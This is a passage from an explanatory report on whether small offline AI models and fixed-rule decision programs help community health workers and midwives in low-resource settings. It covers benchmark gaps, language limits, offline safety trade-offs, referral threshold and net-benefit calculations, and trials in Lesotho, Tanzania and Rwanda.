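The smallest gaps are for open-weight models, which anyone can download. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. But these open-weight models can be any size, and many need as much memory as dozens of phones have. For models that run on a single top gaming graphics card, which costs up to $2,500, Epoch AI estimates a lag of 6 to 12 months, using data up to August 2025.

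Both figures may overstate the abilities of the smaller or cheaper models, because developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with secret questions.

The best evidence for phones is Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), which tested 41 quantised models that need no more than 8 GB of memory. The best of them scored 79% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a cloud model, reached the same score in February 2025, 18 months earlier, according to Epoch AI's records. The phone model has nine billion parameters and used 6.9 GB of memory, more than the midwife's phone can spare. A three-billion-parameter model that used 4 GB scored 67%, which cloud models had passed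 by December 2024, about 20 months earlier.

Models that fit on a phone are much better at reasoning than at recalling facts. In a test of factual knowledge, the best of them answered only 15% of questions correctly. A medical assistant needs many facts, so it matters a great deal whether a model declines to answer or guesses when it lacks one. Artificial Analysis scored how reliably the models declined instead of guessing wrongly. LFM2.5-2.6B, which is small enough for many phones, scored 79%, while one version of the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 1%. The Qwen model was better at reasoning, but in a clinic where nobody can check the answers, the smaller model's tendency to decline could be more useful.

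Models also rank differently when waiting time is limited. Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which is slow on a phone. When Artificial Analysis limited each answer to the text an iPhone 17 Pro can generate in a minute, one of the two top models fell from 63 points to 18 because it rarely finished. Gemma 4 E4B, answering directly, came third with 44. An iPhone 17 Pro is much faster than the phone a rural clinic is likely to buy, so a published score can be based on answers that the midwife would never wait for.

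### Languages other than English

Nearly all of these results are for English, and some other assistants, like MAM-AI, lack their users' own languages. Walusimbi and colleagues plan to add Swahili and Ateso, a language of eastern Uganda, and Google lists local languages among EaseHealth's next steps. Published medical scores for phone-sized models in African and South Asian languages are very hard to find, so there is no good basis for estimating how much accuracy the models lose in those languages.

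A model that fits on a phone probably loses some ability in languages that appear rarely in its training text. A model learns a language from examples, and the internet contains far less Swahili than English, and even less Ateso. The charity that ran the Rwandan pilot said even free cloud chatbots handled Kinyarwanda badly, and a model with a hundredth of the parameters has less room for such languages.

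Language can also interfere with retrieval. MAM-AI's search model and main model both handle several languages, so in principle a nurse could ask a question in Swahili, have the phone search the English guidelines, and get an answer in Swahili. But the search would have to match words across languages, and the main model would have to translate doses and warnings correctly. Ren hasn't measured either step. Even if the phone found the right page, a mistake with "withhold" or "per hour" could reverse the advice on magnesium sulfate.

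An English-only app shuts out health workers and patients who don't read English well, and they may often have the least access to other help. Still, Ren's decision to withdraw the untested Swahili version was reasonable, because nobody knew how often it would be wrong. Having Swahili-speaking clinicians translate the 312 cases and grade the answers would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

### Safety when the phone is on its own

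A local model works when the network is down, when the midwife has no credit left, and even if its maker goes out of business. It also keeps the patient's details on the phone, which matters when the question is about HIV, abortion or violence at home. Aletheia doesn't prompt for names or dates of birth, so a stolen laptop would reveal little about any patient.

The same isolation prevents the maker from seeing errors, so experts can't correct them as they do in the Nigerian hotline trial. If an offline app recommended a tenth of the right penicillin dose, only the nurse and her patient would see the answer, and the nurse would have no reason to report it because it looked correct. By the time the patient became ill again, they might no longer be at the same clinic. The app could make the same error on hundreds of phones without anyone noticing a pattern.

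A maker who discovers that a local model gives dangerous answers still has to replace it on every phone. The first MAM-AI prototype was an entry in Google's Gemma 3n Impact Challenge, a contest based on the model that later gave the dangerous answers. Ren switched models after testing, before the app had gone into use. If 500 midwives had already had the old version, someone would have had to copy a new model onto each of their phones. A cloud provider could have switched models on its own servers, and every user would have had the safer one by their next question.

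New medical guidance is somewhat easier to distribute. MAM-AI's library is separate from its model and less than a tenth of the size, and Kang and colleagues also designed their system so that developers can update the library and the model separately. But a new library doesn't change what the model learned in training, and both can still contain old advice. Ren found 16 cases in which two passages in MAM-AI's library contradicted each other. In one, two WHO documents disagreed about when the active phase of labour starts, with one putting it at the point when the cervix is 4 cm open and the other at 5 cm. The model may receive both passages and follow either.

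Aletheia can't update itself, return to an earlier version or report how people use it. Walusimbi and colleagues argue that a clinic without a dependable connection can't rely on a feature that needs one, and that reporting from a medical tool raises governance questions that shouldn't be settled in a prototype. That is fair for a prototype, but a health ministry that gave out thousands of copies would need some substitute, such as supervisors who bring updates on a memory card and collect usage records when they visit. The ministry could also have the app stop working after a set date unless someone renews it. This would limit how long a faulty version stays in use, but the phones most likely to miss a renewal are in the places hardest to reach.

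HelpMum's assistant stores conversations and technical records while offline and sends them when the phone next connects, which worked in 46 of 47 recorded attempts. Its makers can then look for bad answers, though perhaps weeks too late for the patient. They receive nothing from a phone that never connects. Sending the records also sacrifices some privacy, since the conversations leave the phone.

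Isolation makes a local model safer in one way, because the model stays the same until somebody changes it. A cloud company can replace its model overnight, and last month's test results may no longer apply. This advantage is limited because the same file can behave differently on different phones. Ren found that MAM-AI's model produced an endless row of asterisks when it processed more than about 5,000 tokens of text on his tablet's graphics chip with default settings. The main processor handled the same text correctly. Ren therefore capped the length of the text, but he hasn't tested the cheaper phones that clinics are likely to use.

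Since nobody can step in later, developers of offline tools have more reason to block the worst errors in advance. EaseHealth leaves out doses. Aletheia checks each question against fixed rules before it reaches the model, and refuses requests for doses or prescriptions. In a test with 21 questions, the rules blocked the nine they should have and let the other twelve through. Walusimbi and colleagues point out that, unlike an instruction in a prompt, rules like these keep working when someone replaces the model and can be tested by an inspector.

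Such rules catch only the errors that someone anticipated. The nurse in the syphilis case asked how to treat the patient without mentioning a dose, so a filter that looks for dose requests might have let her question through. Leaving doses out of every answer would have prevented the penicillin error, but the jaundiced baby would still have been at risk, because in that case the drug itself was wrong. Omitting doses would also make the tool less useful to the midwife, who could still look up the three signs for withholding magnesium sulfate but not how much to give.

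## How a less accurate tool can do more good than an accurate one that is out of reach

A local model is useful if it improves on the baseline, even if a cloud model would do better. One tool is *better* than another if its expected benefit over the baseline is larger when averaged over everyone who needed help, including the people it never reached.

A medical test that finds fewer cases can get more people treated, which Gift and colleagues (1999) called the *rapid test paradox*. A laboratory test for chlamydia finds about 90% of infections in women, but the result often takes 10 to 14 days and many women don't come back for it. A rapid test finds fewer infections but gives its result before the woman leaves, so she can start treatment at once.

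Suppose 100 infected women take the laboratory test. It finds 90 of them, and if 55% come back, about 50 get treatment. A rapid test that finds only 60 gets all 60 treated. The rapid test wins whenever

sensitivity of the rapid test > sensitivity of the laboratory test × share of patients who come back

where *sensitivity* is the share of people with a condition whom a test correctly flags. With 55% coming back, the rapid test needs a sensitivity of about 50%. With 80% coming back, it needs 72%. Early treatment also stops women from infecting others while they wait. If every two infected women would infect one more person in that time, the requirement at an 80% return rate drops from 72% to 48% (0.72 ÷ 1.5).

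The paradox doesn't hold everywhere. In a British analysis, the University of Aberdeen (2011) found that usual practice identified and treated more true chlamydia cases than either of two rapid tests. A rapid test adds little where most patients get their laboratory result and act on it, just as a local model adds little for a nurse who can nearly always reach a cloud model.

### Lower requirements for tests that reach more people

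Health agencies have been slow to act on this. *Valuing Simplicity*, an article on tests for use outside laboratories, says that agencies such as WHO judged new tests mainly by their accuracy against a laboratory standard and did not consistently assess how simple they were to use or how patients would get to them.

WHO's experts set lower minimum sensitivities for tuberculosis tests that more people can get, as Kohli, Korobitsyn and colleagues (2025) describe in their paper on the current requirements, *WHO target product profile for TB detection at peripheral settings*. Many people, especially children and people with HIV, can't cough up sputum (mucus from the lungs), so a test that uses a swab or urine reaches patients whom a sputum test misses.

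| Kind of test | Minimum sensitivity with sputum | Minimum sensitivity without sputum |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a basic laboratory | 90% | 80% |
| Portable instrument, usable in a clinic with no laboratory | 85% | 75% |
| No instrument, usable almost anywhere | 80% | 65% |

The experts started from a model of how many patients drop out at each step of getting a tuberculosis diagnosis in Kenya, South Africa and India, published by de Nooy, Ockhuisen and colleagues (2024) in *Trade-offs between clinical performance and test accessibility in tuberculosis diagnosis*. In the model, tests close to the patient could match current case detection with sensitivities as low as 78% for sputum and 70% for other samples. The experts then adjusted the figures after a survey and public comments, and the lowest became 65%.

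WHO still requires *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears, to be above 98% for every kind of test. So it accepts more missed cases in exchange for wider access, but hardly any more false alarms. A language model that makes a cautious health worker refer twice as many healthy children would not meet this standard.

### How sure to be before acting

Counting the cases each tool catches isn't enough to decide which is better, because a tool that flagged every patient would catch every case. Someone also has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each case caught.

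Two American doctors, Pauker and Kassirer, worked out the basic rule, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) derive in *The threshold model revisited*. Let p be the probability that a patient is ill. Treating an ill patient does an amount of good B, compared with leaving them untreated, and treating a healthy patient does an amount of harm H. On average, treatment therefore gains p × B and costs (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

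p ÷ (1 − p) = H ÷ B, which is the same as p = 1 ÷ (1 + B/H)

This value of p is the *treatment threshold*, above which treating the patient is better than not treating. The same reasoning applies to sending a child to hospital, where H is the bus fare, the lost wages and the loss of a bed that another child could have had.

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example that scores outcomes by how bad they are. An illness that doctors find and treat scores 15 points, a missed one scores 95, and an unnecessary intervention scores 5. B is then 95 − 15 = 80 and H is 5, so a false alarm is a sixteenth as bad as a missed case, and the threshold is 5 ÷ 85, or about 6%.

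People can reasonably disagree about these numbers. Djulbegovic and colleagues add to the formula a factor for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. A family that must sell a goat to reach the hospital could sensibly have a higher threshold than one that lives across the road from it. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against defining the illness by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. If "needs referral" meant "will die without a hospital", the formula would count the risk of death twice, in p and in B.

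Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of testing first, which produces two thresholds for the probability of illness. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, she should treat without testing. A test is worth doing only between the two, where its result could change what she does. The same is true of phone tools. A health worker should send a convulsing child to hospital whatever the phone displays, so the tool does not help that child even if it is right.

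In 2006, Vickers and Elkin used the threshold to score whole tools, as *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains. Their measure is called *net benefit*:

net benefit = true positives ÷ N − (false positives ÷ N) × p ÷ (1 − p)

N is the number of patients, true positives are the ill patients the tool flags, false positives are the healthy patients it flags, and p is the treatment threshold. Since p ÷ (1 − p) equals H ÷ B, it sets how much a false alarm counts relative to a missed case. The guide recommends comparing every tool with treating everybody and treating nobody, because a tool that can't beat both isn't worth having.

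### A thousand sick children

In this invented example, a community health worker sees 1,000 sick children, 50 of whom need to go to hospital. On her own, she refers 20 of the 50, along with 95 children who don't need it. If she follows a local tool, she refers 35 of the 50 and 190 others. With a cloud tool, she would refer 45 of the 50 and 95 others, but she can reach it only half the time and uses her own judgement otherwise. On average, that gives her (45 + 20) ÷ 2 = 32.5 correct referrals and 95 needless ones.

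The local tool catches 15 more sick children than she does alone but leads to 95 more needless referrals. It is therefore better than no tool if a needless referral is less than 0.158 times (15 ÷ 95) as bad as a missed case, or just under a sixth. Compared with the unreliable cloud tool, it catches only 2.5 more children and also leads to 95 more needless referrals, so it is better only if a needless referral is less than 0.026 times (2.5 ÷ 95) as bad as a missed case, or about one thirty-eighth.

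The table uses the exchange rate from the illustrative costs above, one sixteenth, which lies between these two limits. It also includes two more options.

| Option | Correct referrals (of 50) | Needless referrals (of 950) | Net benefit per 1,000 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 20 | 95 | 14.1 |
| Local tool | 35 | 190 | 23.1 |
| Cloud tool half the time, worker alone otherwise | 32.5 | 95 | 26.6 |
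| Cloud tool half the time, local tool otherwise | 40 | 142.5 | 31.1 |
| Refer every child | 50 | 950 | −9.4 |

Ranking the options by accuracy would give a very different order. The worker alone makes the right decision for 875 children, and the local tool for only 795. Referring nobody would be the right decision for 950 children but would leave all 50 sick children at home.

Among the options that don't combine the tools, the local tool is best only at exchange rates between about 0.020 and 0.026. Above that range the unreliable cloud tool is better than the local one, and below it false alarms matter so little that referring every child is better still. At an exchange rate of one sixteenth, the cloud tool is the better choice of the two as long as the worker can reach it more than about 36% of the time.

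But she can use both tools. Using the local one only when the cloud one is out of reach gives the highest net benefit in the table. This beats using the cloud tool alone whenever the local tool is better than nothing, because she would otherwise have no tool at those times. A local model is much easier to justify as a backup than as a substitute, provided the worker goes back to the cloud tool when the signal returns.

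Ricks, Kendall and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the potential value of antigen-detection rapid diagnostic tests for COVID-19*, made a similar comparison using plausible ranges for poorer countries. They compared a $5 rapid test that finds 80% of the current infections a laboratory test finds with the laboratory test itself, which costs $20 to $70. With the laboratory test, doctors relied on their own judgement for patients whose results wouldn't arrive in time. Ricks and colleagues ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values for things they couldn't know, such as how good the doctors' judgement was.

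In hospitals, the rapid test prevented more deaths, at a lower cost per death prevented, when doctors' judgement caught fewer than 90% of cases and laboratory results came in time for fewer than 85% of patients. In community clinics, where the aim was to isolate infectious people, it did better under a wide range of assumptions. These conditions are broader than those under which the local tool does better in the invented example, probably in part because of false alarms. The rapid test wrongly flags about 2% of uninfected people, while Ricks and colleagues assumed that hospital doctors without a test result would wrongly suspect COVID-19 in 30% to 80% of them. The rapid test therefore raised fewer false alarms than the doctors' judgement as well as catching more cases, whereas the invented local tool catches more cases only by raising more false alarms.

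### People who would have gone to a clinic

So far we have assumed that everyone who uses the tool would otherwise have had only the unaided health worker, but some might have gone to a clinic instead. *Displacement* is use of the tool by people who would otherwise have had better care. It can make a useful tool harmful even if the tool's answers stay the same.

Let d be the displaced share of users. Suppose the unaided worker catches 40% of the cases that need referral, the tool 70% and a clinic 95%. Without the tool, the users' average would have been 0.40 × (1 − d) + 0.95 × d. With it, they all get 0.70. The difference is

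gain in sensitivity = 0.70 − 0.40 × (1 − d) − 0.95 × d = 0.30 − 0.55d

If no one skips the clinic because of the tool, the tool catches an extra 30% of cases. That gain falls to 19% if a fifth of users skip the clinic and disappears at about 55%, because each user who skips the clinic loses 25 points instead of gaining 30.

Counting false alarms greatly lowers the break-even point. If the clinic makes as many needless referrals as the unaided worker, and a needless referral is again a sixteenth as bad as a missed case, the tool stops being worthwhile when about 33% of its users are displaced. Displaced users save a journey and leave the clinic more time for other patients, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

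The formula also covers a nurse who has a cloud model but uses the local one out of habit. If we replace the clinic's 95% sensitivity with the cloud model's 90%, the gain is 0.30 − 0.50d, which reaches zero when she could have asked the cloud model 60% of the questions she asks the local one.

Testing a model's accuracy can't reveal d, because d depends on what users would have done otherwise. But a health service can try to keep d low by limiting when people use the weaker tool. The tuberculosis guidelines that WHO (2026) issued in March do this for tongue swabs, which are easy to take but miss more cases than sputum. According to WHO's *Low-complexity automated nucleic acid amplification tests (LC-aNAATs) on tongue swabs*, tests on swabs detect 71.4% of cases and clear 98.8% of people without the disease. The 71.4% is below the 80% minimum sensitivity for this kind of test. WHO still allows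 swabs for adults and adolescents, but only when a clinic can't get sputum or a similar sample from them, because they would otherwise go untested.

A separate recommendation covers the portable instruments. WHO's *Near point-of-care nucleic acid amplification tests* gives a sensitivity of 85.4% with sputum and 76.4% with tongue swabs, and again recommends sputum whenever clinics can get it. This rule is easy to follow because a nurse can see whether a patient coughs up a sample. A phone app for patients could ask whether the user can get to a clinic today, but it could not verify the answer, and someone who would rather not pay the fare has a reason to say no.

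### Harm that the tool causes

A referral tool can fail to spot an illness, but a tool that also recommends treatment can hurt a patient who would otherwise have been fine, for example with a wrong dose. Net benefit has no place for this, so the calculation needs another term:

net gain = extra cases caught − w × extra false alarms − k × extra harms

Here w is the weight given to each false alarm, and k is how bad each harm is compared with a missed case. Only the extra harms from using the tool count, because a worker without it also gets some doses wrong.

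In the invented example, the local tool added about nine correct referrals per 1,000 children compared with the worker alone. If a wrong dose is as bad as a missed case, nine extra wrong doses per 1,000 children would cancel that gain. Ren's test of MAM-AI was too small to rule out a rate that high (0.9%). If a fifth of users are also displaced, fewer than four extra wrong doses per 1,000 children would cancel the gain.

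This is a good argument for letting a small model advise on referral but not on drugs, at least until someone has tested the model on thousands of cases. Most of the gain in the example comes from spotting sick children, which doesn't require the model to name a dose. The argument is weaker where the hospital is a day away and the health worker has to start treatment herself.

### Where the calculation breaks down

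The example assumes that a tool's mistakes are unrelated to the worker's. In practice, they will often both miss the same children. Suppose she refers every child that either she or the local tool would flag. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 41 of the 50. If the 35 children the tool catches include all those she would have caught, together they catch only 35, and her judgement adds only false alarms.

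People with tuberculosis who have symptoms are more likely to have bacteria visible under a microscope, because those with more bacteria tend to feel more ill. Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025), in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, cite surveys in which 42% of people with the disease reported symptoms, 41% had visible bacteria, and 22% had both. If the two were unrelated, 17% would have had both.

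A tool's sensitivity depends on whom it is used to test. Kendall and colleagues consider a hypothetical swab test that detects only people with a lot of bacteria. It would find 68% of cases among people who seek care for their symptoms, 55% among people with any cough, and 33% in the general population. Similarly, a language model tested on cases from clinics, where patients are often visibly ill, may do worse for a community health worker going door to door. The extra cases it finds may also be milder, but net benefit gives every case the same value.

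The cloud tool's average has a similar weakness. If the network tends to fail in the rainy season, when malaria is at its worst, a tool that is reachable half the time would be less useful than the table shows, and a local backup would be more useful.

Another problem is that referral helps only if there is somewhere to go. *Effectiveness of rectal artesunate as pre-referral treatment for severe malaria in children* (Hetzel, Okitawutshu and colleagues, 2022) followed 6,286 children under five in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria and Uganda. Health workers give the drug, a suppository, to children with suspected severe malaria before sending them to hospital. It had cut deaths by 26% in an earlier randomised trial, but Hetzel and colleagues found no survival benefit when health services introduced it more widely. In Nigeria, the share of children who died rose from 4.2% before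 the roll-out to 16.1% after.

Many of the children never got the care that was supposed to follow. In the Congo, 65% completed the referral, compared with 57% in Uganda and 41% in Nigeria. Among those who reached the hospitals the researchers were monitoring, 64% in the Congo and none in Nigeria received both an injected malaria drug and the tablets that should come after it.

Researchers disagree about whether the study is evidence of the drug's effect. WHO halted the roll-out because of the study, but Watson, Peto and White (2023), in *The CARAMAL study could not assess the effectiveness of rectal artesunate*, argue that it can't support a causal claim. *WHO should accelerate, not stall, rectal artesunate deployment for pre-referral treatment* also points out that health workers may have given the drug to the sickest children, who were more likely to die anyway. Some researchers suggested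 that the drug reassured parents, who then put off going to hospital, but the study has no reliable evidence of that either. The objections seem right to me about the drug, but they don't undermine the study's figures on referral.

At the Congolese rates, the local tool's 15 extra referrals in the invented example would lead to proper treatment for only about six children. At the Nigerian rates, none would get it, and families who made the journey would still have paid for it. Bad hospital care lowers B and leaves H unchanged, which raises the threshold, so a health worker should be surer that a child is ill before referring them. The needless referrals can also make the care worse, since 95 more healthy children in the queue take up time that the sick ones need. *Pre-referral rectal artesunate is no “magic bullet” in weak health systems* argues that a child with severe malaria is likely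 to die or suffer lasting damage unless every step works, from recognising the illness to treating it in hospital. A phone can improve the recognition and perhaps the decision to refer.

Finally, the formulas need accurate numbers, and the available ones are often too optimistic. A study sponsored by the maker of one rapid chlamydia test reported a sensitivity of over 80%. *Point-of-Care Test for Detection of Urogenital Chlamydia in Women Shows Low Sensitivity* describes an independent study of 912 women at two clinics in Suriname, in which the same test detected only 41.2% of the infections that a laboratory test found. Based on the sponsored study, a clinic should prefer the rapid test unless more than about 80% of women come back for laboratory results, but the independent study lowers that threshold to about 41%.

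The evidence for local models is weaker, because published tests mostly don't measure how many sick children a health worker finds with the model's help. Small errors in that number can change whether the tool is worth using. If the invented local tool caught 50% of cases instead of 70%, it would add five correct referrals to the worker's 20 and still cause 95 needless ones. If each needless referral does one sixteenth as much harm as a correct one does good, the tool would do slightly more harm than good, and the worker would do better without it.

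## Simple decision tools in the hands of community health workers

Researchers have tried few local models on patients, but they have tested fixed-rule decision-support programs in tens of thousands of consultations. These programs work offline, and some of the workers who use them have only a few weeks of training. The trials are useful evidence of what a limited tool on the spot can do when better care is far away.

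### How a fixed-rule program works

Many of the programs for children follow the Integrated Management of Childhood Illness, a set of guidelines that WHO and UNICEF launched in the 1990s. According to *Identifying clinical skill gaps of healthcare workers*, the guidelines aim to prevent deaths before the age of five from malaria, diarrhoea, measles, malnutrition and pneumonia. The health worker checks the child for listed signs and uses them to judge how serious the illness is. She then sends the child to hospital, treats the child herself or explains to the parents what to do at home.

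A program turns the guidelines into a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question. *Implementation and evaluation of a community health workers-led digital integrated diseases screening* (Ngabonziza, Suleiman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program, which community health workers in Rwanda use on their phones. Suppose a mother brings in a three-year-old with a fever and a cough. The program lists danger signs, such as convulsions, and if the child has one, the worker refers the child immediately. Otherwise, the worker does a rapid malaria test because of the fever, and gives malaria tablets if the result is positive. The cough leads to questions about pneumonia, which the worker can also treat if it isn't severe. Other branches cover other patients, such as adults with symptoms of tuberculosis, who go to a clinic for tests.

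Workers often skip steps in the paper guidelines. *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu et al., 2026) reports that health workers in sub-Saharan Africa carry out only about half of the recommended checks. A program can require the worker to answer every question before continuing, but it can't detect whether she examined the child or guessed.

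### Treating high blood pressure in Lesotho

Most of these programs help workers to screen patients or treat short illnesses. Gerber, Sanchez-Samaniego and colleagues (2026), in *Lay community health worker-led care with mobile decision support for uncontrolled hypertension*, went further and let village workers prescribe long-term drugs. Their trial took place in 103 villages in the mountains of Lesotho, in southern Africa. The residents of each village had elected one community health worker, who had no formal medical education. In just over half of the villages, people had to cross a mountain or river or travel more than 10 kilometres to reach a clinic. *Cohort profile* puts household income in these villages at about $42 a month, so the journey is also expensive for them.

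The researchers randomly divided the villages into two groups. The workers screened 6,641 adults and enrolled 547 whose blood pressure was 140/90 or higher. In the referral villages, the worker gave advice on diet and exercise and sent patients to the nearest clinic, then reminded them after six months if they hadn't gone. In the prescribing villages, the worker could also start treatment, with guidance from a program on a tablet computer. The treatment was a single pill combining amlodipine and hydrochlorothiazide, in a low or high strength. If the high strength didn't work, or if the patient had side effects or warning signs, the program advised sending them to the clinic. All the workers had a week of training for the study, and those who prescribed had two more days.

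After a year, 156 of 271 people in the prescribing villages (58%) had blood pressure below 140/90, compared with 130 of 272 in the referral villages (48%). These totals exclude four women who became pregnant. The odds of reaching that level were 1.48 times as high in the prescribing villages, or 1.52 times as high after adjusting for differences such as age and sex (95% interval 1.01 to 2.29). The interval only just excludes 1, which would mean no difference.

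Gerber and colleagues counted anyone without a final reading as a failure. Among people who had one, the difference was larger, at 69% against 55%. But the village workers who treated the patients also took the final readings. Any bias was probably small, because they used automatic monitors and the program averaged two readings, but even a small bias matters when the interval starts at 1.01.

The trial found no relevant difference in safety. Three people died in the prescribing villages and six in the referral villages. Nine people in the prescribing villages had swollen ankles from amlodipine, and the swelling went away when they changed drugs. But that group had only 273 people, so a serious harm that affects one patient in 200 would have had about a one-in-four chance of not appearing.

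### Why the less trained workers did better

The clinic staff had far more training, but many patients never got treatment from them. About 150 people in each group were not taking blood pressure drugs at the start. Over the year, 133 began treatment in the prescribing villages and 56 in the referral villages. As with the rapid tests for chlamydia, getting treatment to more people made up for the provider's limitations.

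The extra 77 people on treatment led to only 26 more people with controlled blood pressure, because the drugs don't work for everyone and some people improve without them. The upper blood pressure reading fell by an average of 19 points in the prescribing villages and 14 in the referral villages. Part of both falls is probably due to the trial choosing people with high readings, since a high reading is often followed by a lower one even without treatment. Without a comparison group, the whole 19-point fall would have looked like the effect of the village workers.

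The prescribing workers' patients were no better at taking their pills. Among people on treatment, 78% had missed no doses in the past four days, compared with 88% in the referral villages, though this difference could be due to chance. The prescribing workers' advantage seems to have come mainly from getting people started on treatment.

Distance may not be the main reason people didn't start treatment at the clinic. If it were, the village workers should have made more difference in the villages hardest to reach. Gerber and colleagues found no clear sign of this, although the trial was too small to rule it out. A worker who brings pills to the house also saves people from queuing and losing a day's work, even when the clinic is nearby.

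Clinics were still an important part of the system. Of the 220 people in care in the prescribing villages after a year, 30 were getting their care from a clinic. Fifteen of them preferred the clinic, and the other fifteen needed drugs that the village worker couldn't prescribe. The result may not carry over to places where the worker can't send such patients to a clinic.

Gerber, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran an inconclusive sister trial in the same villages, reported in *Community health worker-led versus facility-based type 2 diabetes care in rural Lesotho*. They needed 240 people with uncomplicated, poorly controlled diabetes and found only 103. The main measure was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over the past two or three months. After a year, it averaged 6.5% in the prescribing villages and 7.1% in the referral villages. After adjustment, HbA1c was 0.46 percentage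 points lower in the prescribing villages, but the data were compatible with anything from 1.14 points lower to 0.22 points higher.

In the diabetes trial, 92% of these patients were in care after a year in the prescribing villages, compared with 66% in the referral villages. Among all 252 people with diabetes, including those with complicated cases, the figures were 93% and 86%, a difference that could be due to chance. Study staff took the HbA1c measurements, so the main result doesn't depend on workers assessing their own patients. That result points in the same direction as the blood pressure result but adds little certainty.

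### Fewer antibiotics in Tanzania and Rwanda

ePOCT+ is a tablet program for clinics that treat sick children. Its users are nurses and, in Tanzania, clinical officers, so its results say less about lay workers. The program comes with a blood test for anaemia, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, and a test for C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation and helps to show whether a child needs antibiotics.

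*A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of 44,306 consultations in 40 Tanzanian clinics, which were randomly assigned to use ePOCT+ or continue as usual. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 23% of consultations with ePOCT+ and 70% of those without it. These figures leave out consultations with unfinished records, including almost a quarter of those in the ePOCT+ clinics. If every child with an unfinished record had received antibiotics, the difference would shrink from 46 percentage points to 34.

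The clinicians also reported their own prescribing, and may have made it look better than it was. Tan, Kavishe and colleagues therefore had observers watch 450 consultations for *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* (2024). According to a 2026 review, *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, the observers saw clinicians prescribe antibiotics to 37% of children in the ePOCT+ clinics and 76% in the others. This difference of 39 percentage points is between the other two estimates, so the reduction is real and large.

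The children recovered about as well with fewer antibiotics. After a week, parents reported that 3.7% of children in the ePOCT+ group and 3.8% in the other group had not improved or had gone into hospital unexpectedly. Tan and colleagues had planned to accept the program as safe if they ruled out a 30% increase in such failures, and they ruled out an increase of more than about 10%. The ePOCT+ group was no healthier after a week, so the benefit is less needless medicine and less pressure on bacteria to become resistant.

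In Rwanda, Kulinkina and colleagues found almost the same fall in prescribing, from 70.5% to 24.5%. They divided 32 health centres into two groups by area rather than at random, gave one group the program and let the other start five months later. This resembles how a government would introduce the program, but the two groups may have had different patients from the start.

That makes one worrying result hard to interpret. In the clinics with ePOCT+, 0.66% of children died or were later hospitalized without a referral, compared with 0.36% in the other clinics. After adjustment, the risk was 1.88 times as high (confidence interval 1.11 to 3.15). Kulinkina and colleagues suspect that children in the first group of clinics were sicker to begin with, because they saw no clear increase when the other clinics adopted the program. But the adjusted risk there was still 1.64 times as high (confidence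 interval 0.94 to 2.85), which doesn't rule out harm.

The randomised trial in Tanzania is more reassuring. Nine children died with ePOCT+ and 11 without, and 0.4% of children in each group were later admitted to hospital without a referral. But the Rwandan researchers could not reach the families of about 30% of the children in their study, and parents whose child has died or is in hospital may be especially hard to reach.

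### Fewer referrals in Rwanda

Ngabonziza and colleagues studied their screening tool with 600 community health workers in five Rwandan districts. The workers referred 44.9% of the people they saw from April to July 2024, compared with 59.2% in the same months of 2023, when they used paper forms. The rate fell by 14 percentage points, or 24%.

Much of the fall came from one district, Rwamagana, where the referral rate dropped from 79.8% to 32.5%. In each of the other four districts, it dropped by 14% to 17% of its earlier level. Something else may have changed in Rwamagana that year. The 2023 figures also come from a much larger group of workers, and those in the pilot may have been more motivated or better with phones.

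Fewer referrals are an improvement if the people who stayed in the village didn't need a clinic. But a tool that missed half the serious cases would also reduce referrals. Ngabonziza and colleagues found no evidence of harm, but they did not follow up the patients, so they had little chance of finding any.

The lower referral rate could mean worse care for people with tuberculosis. The program flagged 431 people as possible cases, and under its rules they should all have been sent to a clinic for testing, but the workers referred only 113 of them, or 26%. If they had referred the other 318 as well, the overall referral rate would have been about 55%, not far below the 59% of the year before. Some of the 318 may have been tested another way, but an untested person with tuberculosis can infect the rest of the household.

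### Mixed results elsewhere

Similar programs have often had less effect on antibiotic prescribing. Tan and colleagues list studies in Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, South Africa and Uganda that found a smaller reduction than theirs, or none. In Kenya and Senegal, a program for children under five reduced prescribing by 15% to 23%.

Reviews of the whole field have found weak or mixed evidence that decision tools help. Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, found only eight studies for its *Effect of decision-support tools on mobile phones on primary health care* (2021) and couldn't tell whether the tools made health workers more likely to follow recommended practice. *Digital tracking, provider decision support systems, and targeted client communication* (2025), a later review of 18 studies, covers programs that also keep patient records or send patients messages.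 It found possible benefits for care and for patients' health in some situations and little or no difference in others. *Use of Technology to Support Health Care Providers Delivering Care* (2025), which covers 17 earlier reviews of decision support, reports general agreement that well-run tools can help, but rates the evidence as low in certainty.

Tools can also look better in tests than in clinics. *Assessing the impact of mHealth interventions in low- and middle-income countries*, a 2014 review, describes an experiment with simulated patients in which guidelines on a phone cut health workers' errors by 33%. In a real clinic, with a queue outside, the worker may not open the program.

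In the Rwandan ePOCT+ study, nurses completed 75% of consultations in the program during the first five months and the same share in the next five. That left a quarter of children without its help, and 36% in the clinics that started later. Many nurses had to enter the same details again in paper registers or another computer system. Nurses also overruled the program, which had not recommended about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed.

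Community health workers may find such programs harder to use than nurses do. In a survey before the Rwandan screening pilot, 32% of the workers could not make a call on a smartphone. After the pilot, 94% agreed that the tool saved time compared with paper, but 64% said they had not had enough training.

### How much of the benefit came from the software

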